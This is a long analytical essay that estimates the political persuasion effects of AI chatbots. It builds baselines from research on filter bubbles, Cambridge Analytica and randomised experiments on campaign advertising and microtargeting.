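# Forecasting AI persuasion from what microtargeting and filter bubbles turned out to do

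## What is being forecast, and the two earlier alarms

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a political argument and defend it when someone argues back. Many researchers, governments and AI companies have warned that somebody could use them to shift public opinion on a large scale. Turning that warning into a forecast requires specifying how much AI systems will change the opinions, votes or actions of a given population, by when, and compared with what.

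Estimates of how persuasive AI is depend on what it is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched an unrelated video, another watched a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, and the third talked with a chatbot that made the same case. The chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points compared with the unrelated video, but the researchers detected no difference between the chatbot and the teacher. A forecast of whether chatbots persuade people should therefore start from the 13 points, but the starting estimate should be much nearer zero if the question is whether they give campaigns a power that campaigns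 lack today.

Twice before, a new way of choosing what people see online set off a similar worry.

### The filter bubble

In 2011 Eli Pariser, a former executive director of the American campaigning group MoveOn.org, published *The Filter Bubble*, about websites that select content to suit each user. In a radio interview, The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser* (2011), he defined the bubble as the "private, unique universe of information" that this selection creates around a person. People had always picked sympathetic newspapers and channels, but Pariser thought personalisation was different because users cannot see it, did not choose it and can hardly get out of it. Unlike someone who turns on Fox News, someone who searches Google does not know even roughly what will be left out.

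Pariser's best-known evidence was a pair of Google searches from spring 2010, when oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was spilling into the Gulf of Mexico. He asked two friends to google "BP". One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information and, apart from an advertisement by BP, nothing about the spill on the first page. Pariser also noticed that his conservative friends' links had vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on them less often. In *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding from You*, an extract from the book that appeared in GOOD, he argued that democracy requires citizens to share facts, and that they were instead getting "parallel but separate universes".

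Both friends, though, were educated, left-leaning women from the Northeast. The comparison showed that Google's results varied, but not that they varied with politics, and Pariser had to ask his readers to imagine what an elderly Republican in Texas would see. He had described a change in the messages that reach people, but the searches did not measure whether that change affected anyone's opinions.

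### Cambridge Analytica

The alarm over Cambridge Analytica was about directly changing people's minds. The firm, a brand of the British SCL group, sold microtargeting, which means choosing or writing political messages for small groups or individuals based on data about them. The morning after the November 2016 American election, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, announced that the firm's "revolutionary approach to data-driven communication" had played an integral part in Donald Trump's win.

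*Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016) describes the firm's claims in detail. Two months before the election, Nix told a New York audience that his company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States on a standard psychological scale of openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He showed how a campaign might then promote gun rights with different ads for different personalities. Neurotic and conscientious voters would see a burglar's hand smashing a window, while closed and agreeable ones would see a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset. The approach resembled earlier research by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had used an average of 68 Facebook "likes" per person to tell Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy. Predicting a person's party is very different from changing it, as some specialists said at the time.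 Eitan Hersh, a Yale political scientist, called the firm's claims "basically impossible", according to IAPP's *Company says it can determine voters personality to help target for campaigns*, a digest of the Washington Post's reporting.

The US Federal Trade Commission later found that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to harvest data from tens of millions of Facebook users, as Bloomberg Law's *Cambridge Analytica Misled Facebook Users, FTC Finds* (2019) reported. National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* notes that the Commission could take the alleged facts as true because the firm never answered the complaint.

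The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined the firm's methods more closely, going through 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. In a closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described the methods as "in the main, well recognised processes". Most of the data science used open-source software. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower", and internal messages showed scepticism among the firm's own staff. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. Among the datasets it traced to September 2015, the personality inventories covered 30 million people, with ten data points each. Grassegger had also called the firm integral to the Brexit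 campaign, but the ICO found no involvement in the referendum beyond some initial enquiries.

The ICO examined the firm's data and methods, and it could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used the Facebook-derived data. Its findings are a good reason to distrust Nix's talk of a revolutionary technique, but they don't show how many votes the firm changed. Measuring the effect of advertisements takes experiments, and psychologists have since run some on advertisements that match a reader's personality.

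### Receiving a message and accepting it

Pariser and Nix were talking about different stages of persuasion. The standard way to separate them in political science is the two-step model of opinion change in Zaller's (1991) *Information, Values, and Opinion*, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Pariser's thesis was about reception, while Nix claimed to have raised acceptance. Chen and colleagues apply the same two steps to chatbots, and they complain that almost all research on AI persuasion leaves out reception because it starts with a participant who is already reading or talking.

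A forecaster needs two further terms, one for time and one for opposition. That gives a working formula:

population shift = share reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts × one-sidedness

One-sidedness is the share of messages pushing one way minus the share pushing the other. If 60% of the messages about a ballot measure favour it and 40% oppose it, one-sidedness is 0.2. If the messages split evenly, it is zero, and the average opinion does not change however persuasive each message is. The term follows Zaller's extension of the two-step model, in which two opposing flows of messages reach the public at once and vary in their relative intensity. He used the extended model to explain American opinion on the Vietnam War.

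Zaller's work also provides a basis for the lasting share. *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (Zaller, 1992) treats a survey answer as a report of whatever considerations are on a person's mind at that moment. On this view, attitudes change when people take in new considerations that permanently alter how they are likely to answer. A question asked two minutes after a conversation measures this permanent change together with the effect of considerations that are only fresh in mind.

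Chen and colleagues collected enough figures to try the formula. They ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot, so the share reached is 0.88%. In the survey, the effect was 13 points immediately afterwards and about 5 points a month later, so the lasting share is 0.38. If nobody argues the other side, one-sidedness is 1, and the effect is 0.0088 × 13 × 0.38 × 1 = 0.04 points, or about four extra supporters for every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. If messages are split 60 to 40, the effect is less than one extra supporter per 10,000.

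This simplification can mislead in some predictable ways. For one, its terms depend on one another. In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive more messages and are also quicker to reject the ones that clash with their values. Suppose a campaign reaches 80% of the attentive half of the public and moves them by 1 point, and reaches 20% of the inattentive half and moves them by 5. The true shift is 0.9 points, but multiplying the average reach (50%) by the average effect (3 points) gives 1.5. The formula should use the effect on the people the campaign reaches, who may be quite unlike the people who sign up for surveys.

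The formula also assumes that opposing messages cancel, and a national average can hide one-sidedness within groups. If half the country gets four in five of its messages from the left, and the other half gets four in five from the right, one-sidedness is zero for the country as a whole and 0.6 within each half. This is roughly what Pariser feared, and a forecaster who shares that fear has to calculate one-sidedness separately for each group.

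Changing people's opinions also may not change their votes. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, two decades after his book, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of the model was sound. But he pointed to research by Gabriel Lenz in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions on issues and then gave those positions little weight when they made political choices.

### One chatbot, several effect sizes

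Researchers estimate the effect of a message in two main kinds of experiment. The results can look very different for the same message, such as a hypothetical chatbot's argument for a local ballot measure.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, have some talk with this chatbot and others chat about something unrelated, and ask for everyone's view immediately afterwards. Suppose support is 8 points higher among those who heard the argument. A field experiment randomises people in their ordinary lives and measures the outcome later. Suppose researchers email an invitation to a random 5,000 of 10,000 voters and leave the rest alone. Only 1,000 of the invited voters have the conversation. Two weeks later, 50.4% of the invited group support the measure, against 50.0% of the rest.

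The gap of 0.4 points is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of an invitation on everyone invited, including those who ignored it. Dividing it by the share who took part gives the effect on participants, 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that this calculation assumes the invitation alone has no effect on people who never have the conversation. Chen and Huang (2025) argue in *Generalizing causal effects with noncompliance* that the effect on those who take up a treatment is often more relevant for policy. A forecast for a whole population also needs the share of people reached.

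So the same chatbot could be reported as having an effect of 8, 2 or 0.4 points. The drop from 2 to 0.4 is arithmetic, but the drop from 8 to 2 is harder to account for, because paid participants attend closely, may differ from other voters, and answer before other events can affect their views. Experts disagree about how big that drop usually is. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would carry over to the real world for a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. For a survey effect of 13 points, that range implies a real-world effect of 0.1 to 8 points.

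Units add to the confusion. Many studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out the answers are, so that readers can compare results from different scales. An effect of 2 points is 0.04 SD on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, where one SD is 50 percentage points, but 0.08 SD on a rating from 0 to 100 where one SD is 25 points.

### What a null result rules out

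With 5,000 voters in each group, chance alone gives the 0.4-point gap a standard error of about 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.6 to 2.4 points. The interval includes zero, and an intent-to-treat effect much above 2.4 points would be hard to square with the data. The experiment therefore gives an upper bound on the effect, though a headline would probably announce that the chatbot had none.

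The field experiment puts a much looser bound on the effect among people who had the conversation. By EGAP's rule of thumb, the standard error grows in the same proportion as the estimate, so it is also divided by 0.2, which gives an interval of about −8 to 12 points. That interval includes the 8 points from the survey experiment, so the field experiment's null result does not contradict the survey. Ruling out an effect of more than 3 points on the people exposed, at the same take-up and with an estimate of exactly zero, would require over 100,000 voters.

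Other null results are much more informative. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. The difference in effect was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, so the upper end of the confidence interval was about 0.065. The chatbot's whole effect was 0.363. Posing as a human therefore probably added less than a fifth of the total, at least on this issue and immediately after the conversation. Five weeks later, the interval reached 0.09 and the chatbot's effect had shrunk to 0.206, so posing as a human could have accounted for nearly half of the remaining effect.

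### What a persuasion ceiling could mean

People who look back at the two alarms often conclude from past experiments that persuasion has a ceiling. This can mean a limit on reach, because only so many people will watch, read or talk. It can mean a limit on the effect per exposure, because even people who take in the best possible message will change their views only so much. Or it can mean the effect that remains after time has passed and the other side has replied.

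A new technology could lift one of these limits and leave the others in place. The shift of 0.04 points in the Meta calculation was small mainly because fewer than one person in a hundred started talking to the chatbot. The calculation assumes that those who did talk moved by 13 points at first. Someone who saw only the final figure might conclude that chatbots cannot persuade, and would then struggle to predict what happens when people bring up politics with a chatbot they already use every day, without needing an advertisement to lead them to it.

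For the same reason, a limit observed for one kind of message may not apply to another. A chatbot, unlike a 30-second advertisement, can answer a person's objections, but early evidence does not show that this gives it an advantage. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Chen and colleagues found that real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, or slightly more so. The long record of experiments on political advertising, in which most advertisements had no detectable effect, is therefore a reasonable first guess for AI persuasion, but it sets an upper limit only for advertising.

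## Setting a baseline from experiments on political advertising

A base rate is the average outcome of earlier attempts of the same kind. Forecasters start from it and then adjust for whatever is new about the case. Because AI persuasion has only a short record, they can take a base rate from political campaigning, which has a long record and which researchers have studied in dozens of randomised experiments. Most of these experiments tested American campaigns, and most measured support for a candidate rather than opinion on an issue, so the base rate is a weaker guide to persuasion in other countries or on issues.

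### Contact in the last weeks of a campaign

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the broadest summary. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing, television and online advertisements, and added nine of their own. They measured the percentage of voters who backed the campaign's candidate and, where they could, used the effect on people the campaign reached.

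When a campaign contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and the most optimistic reading is one in 175. Only two of the 29 estimates behind the average were statistically significant. In one, the candidate knocked on doors in person. In the other, the campaign had first surveyed voters individually to find those it might persuade, and most voters do not answer such surveys.

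The average effect in their own nine studies was also zero. These studies are the closest thing in this literature to a conversation with a chatbot, because canvassers from a group called Working America asked each voter which issue mattered most and then explained the candidates' records on it. The voters certainly received the message, since they spent several minutes talking about the election on the doorstep rather than seeing an advertisement they could scroll past. Nearly all of these conversations still left votes on election day unchanged.

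Kalla and Broockman did find effects under some conditions:

- **Ballot measures.** Contact moved the vote by 3.2 points on average (1.4 to 5.0).
- **Primaries.** The average was 4.5 points. They describe this effect as clear, but the interval for the pooled estimate runs from −1.4 to 10.4.
- **Early contact.** When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result at once, the average was 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). Leaving out one study with mostly null results raises it to 3.2 (1.3 to 5.0).
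- **Tested targeting.** Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which groups of voters responded, and then concentrated on them. In one state, Kalla and Broockman report, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The method found such groups only in some elections.

Their explanation is that voters in a general election have a party label to go by, and by autumn have already learned from the news whatever a campaign might tell them. In primaries and ballot measures they have no such label, and in spring they have not yet learned as much from the news. If this is right, the near-zero average applies when voters have little left to learn, and it would be a poor guide to questions that most people have never thought about.

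### One more advertisement

A field experiment can find no effect because people ignored the message. A survey experiment largely removes that possibility by having participants watch it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments, week after week, during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements or, in the control group, one for car insurance. More than 90% of those assigned to a campaign advertisement later recalled seeing one.

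On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the 95% confidence interval is about −0.7 to 2.1. Participants answered right after watching.

Coppock and colleagues tested whether the average effect was small because large effects offset one another, with some advertisements working well on some people and backfiring on others. They compared attack advertisements with positive ones, candidates with outside groups, primaries with the general election, contested states with safe ones, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. The differences were small, and in most of their tests the variation was no greater than chance would produce. Their best estimate of the standard deviation of true effects across advertisements was 2 points on voting intentions,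 so a rare advertisement could still have an effect of 4 or 5 points among people made to watch it. They did not measure personality, so their evidence does not directly test the personality targeting that Cambridge Analytica sold.

### Two tests of whole campaigns

A single advertisement is a small part of a campaign, and the pollster Mark Mellman has compared field experiments on advertising to a health study in which one group eats a single potato chip. The comparison fits some of these experiments well. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested Facebook and Instagram advertisements in a 2018 Florida congressional race and found a very small effect on vote share, but the advertisements appeared 1.1 million times in an area with over 800,000 potential voters, which is only once or twice per voter on average.

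Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested a far larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on 536 online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five contested states. It aimed at voters whom statistical models placed in the middle, neither firmly for nor against Trump and neither certain to vote nor certain to stay at home, and later narrowed this to people who followed politics less. Before the campaign began, it set aside a random group who would see none of its advertisements. The analysis covers 1,999,282 voters, 287,735 of them in that control group. Facebook could match about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, and each matched voter received 754 advertisement impressions on average. (An impression is one appearance of an advertisement on a person's screen.)

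Official records showed who had voted. The advertisements changed turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so dividing by the 60% match rate gives a still very narrow interval, roughly −0.5 to 0.3 points, for the people who could have seen the advertisements.

Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points is just statistically significant (p = 0.036). Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare voters by party registration, but the records lacked it for most of the sample. They used modelled support for Trump instead, a change they made after seeing data on early voting. The finding is plausible but not firm. Voting records do not show whom anyone voted for, so the experiment could not detect voters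 who switched from Trump to Biden.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run with Meta. The researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and, for a random subset, replaced every political advertisement with a non-political one during the six weeks before the 2020 election. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Participants knew that the researchers might alter their feeds, but not that the change would involve advertising.

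In a separate arm of the Facebook experiment, which addressed microtargeting, Meta removed only "list-targeted" advertisements. These are aimed, using data the advertiser supplies, at people on an uploaded list, visitors to the advertiser's website, or users whom Facebook's algorithm judges similar to either. List-targeted advertisements made up 62% of all political advertisements in the control group and about 90% of those by groups with financial ties to the presidential campaigns. Removing them cut political advertisements from 23 to 10 a week, and advertisements by those groups from 4.7 to 0.55.

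Allcott and colleagues measured nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout and vote choice. No effect remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, either in the two Facebook arms or on Instagram.

### What the null results rule out

Allcott and colleagues report that their intervals exclude effects above 0.043 SD on knowledge, polarisation, the perceived legitimacy of the election and political participation, and above 0.024 SD on favourability towards Trump. These are the upper ends of the intervals for removing advertisements. The estimates and standard errors in their supplement imply a lower limit of nearly −0.06 SD for the first four outcomes. Effects of either size would be tiny. By comparison, college graduates in the control groups scored 0.67 SD higher on political knowledge than other participants.

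The article gives the bound on turnout as 0.0069 "percentage points", but the supplement codes turnout as 1 for people who said they voted and 0 for those who did not, so the bound is 0.69 percentage points. It rules out only that removing the advertisements *raised* turnout by more than that. On Facebook, removing all political advertisements lowered turnout by an estimated 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the advertisements could have raised it by as much as 2.6 points. Based on official records, which the team could match to about half the participants, the advertisements could have added at most 1.3 points.

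Vote choice has a similar problem. The team scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, so a change of 0.01 is one percentage point in the margin between the candidates. Removing all political advertisements from Facebook shifted the score by 0.005 towards Trump, with an interval of about −0.015 to 0.025. The interval therefore includes a change of more than two points in the margin among these users, which is larger than Biden's winning margins in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, all under one point.

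Removing only the list-targeted advertisements raised the Trump score by 0.027 (p = 0.007), as though targeted advertising had helped Biden. Allcott and colleagues think this is probably chance, because removing all advertisements, including the targeted ones, had no such effect. The shift also came mainly from people expected to see few political advertisements, when heavy viewers should have changed most. Favourability towards Trump, positions on issues and votes in state-level races also showed no matching change.

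The result is also one of 27 tests, covering nine outcomes in three arms. If the tests were independent and advertising did nothing, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in six. After correction for multiple testing, the result is not significant (q = 0.158, against a threshold of 0.05). These are good reasons to give it little weight. But the difference between the two Facebook arms is itself borderline, and a forecaster need not assume that targeted advertising has exactly zero effect.

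### Supporters, donors and opposing advertisements

One objection to these null results is that most of the advertisements were not meant to change anyone's vote. In the Facebook control group, 46% of presidential advertisements were requests for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Campaigns showed them overwhelmingly to their own supporters, and independents saw the fewest. Allcott and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation for their results. Their experiment measured the effect of advertising as campaigns used it in 2020, which may be well below the effect it could have.

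The other studies partly fill the gap. Acronym's advertisements were meant to persuade voters in the middle, but the experiment measured turnout. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured voting intentions among all kinds of voters, but only after one or two advertisements. None of these experiments combines heavy exposure to persuasive advertising, an audience of undecided voters and a measure of how they voted. A forecaster would most like to have that combination, and its absence is a reason to keep the upper end of the baseline above the averages.

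Opposing advertisements might also cancel each other out when both sides make equal efforts. Kalla and Broockman argue that this cannot explain their results, because they randomly assigned individuals to groups, and an opponent who does not know which voters are in the treatment group cannot respond to those voters alone. They also consider whether voters had received so much campaign material that one more piece made no difference. This is less likely for doorstep conversations, because most voters in their canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit.

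The effects of the two parties' advertisements may have cancelled out in the Facebook experiment, because Meta removed both sets at once. People mostly saw advertisements from their own side, so Allcott and colleagues could estimate the effect for each party's supporters separately. Seeing the advertisements moved Democrats' votes by 2.3 points of margin towards Biden and Republicans' by 1.3 points towards Trump. Averaged over both groups, the shift towards a person's own party was 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. This is not statistically significant, but it is much further from zero than the overall result, in which the two shifts largely offset each other, an example of the one-sidedness problem described earlier.

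### Fading and adding up

Early contact seems to work better than late contact, so experiments in the final weeks might miss the period when campaigns change minds. But the early gains fade. Kalla and Broockman's collection includes two studies that measured the effect of the same early contact twice. In a race for governor, television advertisements raised support for a candidate by 5.4 points (2.0 to 8.9) when measured immediately, but the later estimate was −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6). In the other study, the estimated effect of campaign mail fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. The later intervals are wide enough to include an effect of two or three points, but both estimates are close to zero.

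Acronym's campaign offers some evidence for advertising early. The gap between Biden leaners and Trump leaners was 1.0 point in early voting and 0.3 points in the opposite direction for in-person voting. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the first advertisements may have reached people before they had made up their minds, or that early voters may have voted before the effects decayed. They made this comparison only after the fact and call it exploratory.

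How quickly persuasion fades probably depends on what people hear next. Chen and colleagues found that 38% of their chatbot's effect on opinions about college fees remained after a month, but no rival campaign was arguing with participants in the meantime. In a race for office, the news and the opponent give voters other things to consider every day. Forecasts should therefore assume that effects fade faster in a contested election than on an obscure policy.

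On the other hand, the effects of advertisements could add up, so that hundreds of them matter a great deal even though one does not. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck raise this possibility and note that their advertisements worked about equally well in contested states, where people see many more of them. This suggests that the effect of each additional advertisement does not fall quickly.

The Facebook experiment, by contrast, suggests that an advertisement seen in the feed had at most about a twentieth of the effect of one seen in a survey, if the survey's uncertain estimate is right. Over the six weeks, the average partisan saw 55 more advertisements from their own side than from the opposing side. Together, those 55 shifted the margin by at most 4.2 points, or less than 0.08 points each. An advertisement in the survey experiments shifted voting intentions by 0.7 points, or about 1.4 points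 of margin if the people it moved switched candidates. Inattention, fading effects, diminishing returns and appeals for money could all contribute to the difference.

A more direct comparison comes from people whom the team expected to see more political advertisements than the median user. Their surplus of impressions from their own side was 103, nearly double the overall figure, but the estimated shift was the same 2.0 points. This gives no sign that the effect grows with more advertisements, though the standard error of 1.2 points is too large to rule that out.

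### Where advertising has moved more votes

The largest estimate of the effect of online advertising comes from Mexico, where a Facebook campaign costing about $17,400 told voters how their local incumbents had performed before the 2018 municipal elections. Enríquez and colleagues measured the effect on votes in 13,254 precincts. Allcott and colleagues converted the result into 23 net votes per 1,000 impressions, compared with 0.35 in their own experiment. At about four impressions per voter, the Mexican result corresponds to 4.6 percentage points of vote share.

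The standard error on the Mexican figure is large, equivalent to 2.8 points of vote share, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 10 points. Even so, the contrast with the United States is what we would expect if Kalla and Broockman's explanation is right, because the Mexican advertisements gave voters facts about officials whom national news rarely covers.

Television shows the same pattern. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), compared places with different amounts of advertising and found much larger effects in races further down the ballot than in presidential ones. They did not randomise the advertising, and The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* quotes them warning that there are "significant limitations to what we know" about its effects on elections. In the governor's race, where researchers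 did randomise television advertising, the initial effect was large but faded quickly.

### Votes per thousand dollars

A campaign deciding what to buy cares more about the cost per vote than the size of an effect. In the Facebook experiment, the 55 extra own-side advertisements per person cost $25.10 per thousand, or about $1.39 per person. If they gained 0.020 net votes per person, they gained 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30.

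"Net votes" here means the change in the margin. Turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home adds one, and winning over an opponent's voter adds two, so 30 net votes could come from as few as 15 people. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same team says $1,000 could have bought at most 30 net votes. That limit depends on which advertisements count as presidential. A narrower definition, based on financial ties to the campaigns, counts fewer of the advertisements people saw, so the same effect came from less money and the limit rises to 77.

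Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated that television advertising costs $170 per vote, or about six votes per $1,000. To match that rate, the Facebook advertisements would have needed to shift the margin among the people who saw them by only 0.8 points, which is well within the interval. An experiment would need roughly 14 times as many participants to detect an effect that small reliably. The most precise experiment on vote choice and online advertising therefore cannot distinguish advertising that has no effect from advertising that is as cost-effective as television.

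Allcott and colleagues also converted earlier field experiments to the same unit. The table uses 2020 American advertising prices for all of them, and the intervals are based on the published standard errors.

| Election | Net votes per $1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (broad definition) | 14 | −1 to 30 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 35 | −26 to 96 |
| Texas Republican primary for lieutenant governor, 2014 | 28 | −72 to 128 |
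| Berlin state election, 2016 | 37 | −14 to 88 |
| US House, Florida, 2018 | −15 | −636 to 606 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 920 | −189 to 2,029 |

Every interval includes zero, but five of the six estimates are positive. Weighting the American and German results by their precision gives an average of about 17 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from 3 to 32. This calculation is crude because the 2020 experiment supplies over four-fifths of the weight and researchers may have left null results unpublished. Kalla and Broockman asked around and heard of at least five experiments that nobody had written up. Still, the average suggests that the effect of online advertising is probably small rather than zero.

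Acronym's campaign gained few votes for its money through turnout alone. It spent about $2.70 for each voter it targeted. If every additional Biden leaner who voted chose Biden, and every additional Trump leaner who stayed home would have chosen Trump, the campaign gained about 0.35 net votes per 100 people in those two groups, or 1.3 per $1,000. This excludes any votes gained by persuading people to switch candidates, which the experiment could not measure.

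Small effects can nevertheless be worth buying. Biden carried Arizona in 2020 by about 10,500 votes, and at television advertising's average cost per vote, that many votes would cost less than $2 million. A campaign could not count on that rate, since both parties were already advertising heavily there and additional spending probably wins fewer votes per dollar. Donations are another reason to advertise. The Facebook results rule out a return of more than $2,208 in contributions per $1,000 spent, but they leave open a smaller return that still exceeds the spending, so ads could pay for themselves without persuading anyone.

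Heavy spending on advertising, or on AI persuasion, is weak evidence that it has a large effect on people, because a buyer in a close race can reasonably pay for an effect too small for any of these experiments to detect.

### A starting range

For the last two months of a contest between well-known candidates of opposing parties, a forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that one side's messages shift vote share by 0 to 1 percentage point among the people they reach, with about 2 points as the outer limit. Campaign contact had an average effect of 0.13 points. A single advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 points in surveys, and six weeks of mostly own-party advertising on Facebook moved the margin by 2.0 points, which is about 1 point of vote share if voters switched sides. The intervals around these three estimates extend up to 0.55, 2.1 and 2.1 points.

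The range should be higher for questions without a party label. For ballot measures, 1 to 5 points is a fair starting range. The same range may apply to local races in which voters know little about the candidates, although the evidence for those is much less precise. Contact several months before a general election may have an immediate effect of 2 or 3 points, but the best guess is that almost none of it remains on election day.

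These numbers fit into the formula for population shift with two adjustments. First, the lasting share should be close to 1, because researchers in the field experiments measured votes at or near the election, so the late-campaign range already includes most of the fading. Second, the one-sidedness term still has to account for opposition, because the range describes what one side's messages add while the other side's stay the same. If a campaign reaches 20% of voters in a presidential race with an effect of 0.5 points, and its opponent does nothing new in reply, the population shifts by 0.1 points. If the opponent does reply, the shift is smaller.

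The range applies to messages that campaigns pay to show people, in countries where voters already have firm party loyalties and plenty of political news. It includes canvassing, which is somewhat closer to conversation than advertising is, but a canvasser visits once, uninvited, and voters know that the canvasser wants something from them.

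## What tailoring a message to its audience adds

A language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, something no campaign could afford when people wrote the messages. How far this should raise the starting range depends on the gain from tailoring, which is how much more effect a message has when it is chosen or written for a particular person than the best single message for everyone would have. A tailored message can persuade people even if the tailoring added nothing to its effect.

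### When different messages suit different people

Tailoring helps only to the extent that different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign to expand a town's bus service has one message about household costs and another about clean air. Half the voters are under 50. The table shows two ways the voters might respond, in percentage points of added support.

| Message | Under 50 | 50 and over | Average |
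|---|---|---|---|
| **If the cost message is best for both groups** | | | |
| Cost message | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean-air message | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Best message for each group | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **If each group has its own best message** | | | |
| Cost message | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean-air message | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best message for each group | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Wrong message for each group | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the top half of the table, younger voters are easier to persuade than older ones, but tailoring gains nothing because the cost message works best on everybody. In the bottom half, it gains half a point. In general:

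gain from tailoring = average effect of each group's best message − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring appears to add more when the tailored message is compared with a weaker one. In the bottom half of the table, the tailored message gains 0.5 points over the best single message, 1 point over a message picked at random and 2 points over a message meant for the other group. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages would make tailoring look four times as valuable as it is to a campaign that already knows its best message.

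If the campaign puts a quarter of the voters in the wrong group, the average effect falls from 3.5 points back to 3, and the gain from tailoring disappears.

Campaigns can also use data to decide whom to contact. If the bus campaign could afford to reach only half the voters, and the cost message was the best one for everyone, it should contact the under-50s. Working America's tested targeting in 2016 was an example. This kind of targeting can work even when everyone receives the same message, so its success is not evidence that tailoring works.

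Political advertisements have small and uniform effects, which is a reason to expect little from tailoring. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) contrasts these effects with the claim that microtargeting swings elections.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain from tailoring directly in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study*, in 2022 they showed over 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. Some advertisements supported President Biden's proposed immigration reform, and others opposed a universal basic income. The researchers used the participants' answers to find the best advertisement overall and to train a machine-learning model to predict which would work best on whom.

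The researchers then recruited over 5,000 more people. Apart from a control group, each person saw the best advertisement overall, one picked at random, or the one the model chose for them. The model's choice was about 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. On immigration it was more than twice as persuasive, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the research. The gain on basic income was therefore presumably well below 70%.

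The model used between one and four personal characteristics, and one worked as well as several. Party may account for most of the differences in how people respond to arguments about these policies. Using more characteristics also makes each group smaller and its average less precise. Suppose a campaign tests 20 advertisements on 10,000 people, with 500 seeing each one. Splitting them by party leaves 250 in each group, and on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, each group's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Splitting them again by sex and four age bands leaves about 31 in each group and raises the standard error to 4.5 points. That is larger than most differences in effect between political advertisements, so the campaign would often choose the wrong one. Machine learning reduces this problem by pooling similar groups, but it can't remove it.

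Targeting messages with more data can help in other fields. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of messages encouraging people to choose efficient light bulbs, reports that targeting on the 20 most influential characteristics improved the average energy score by 0.04 over the best uniform message, compared with 0.01 when targeting on ten.

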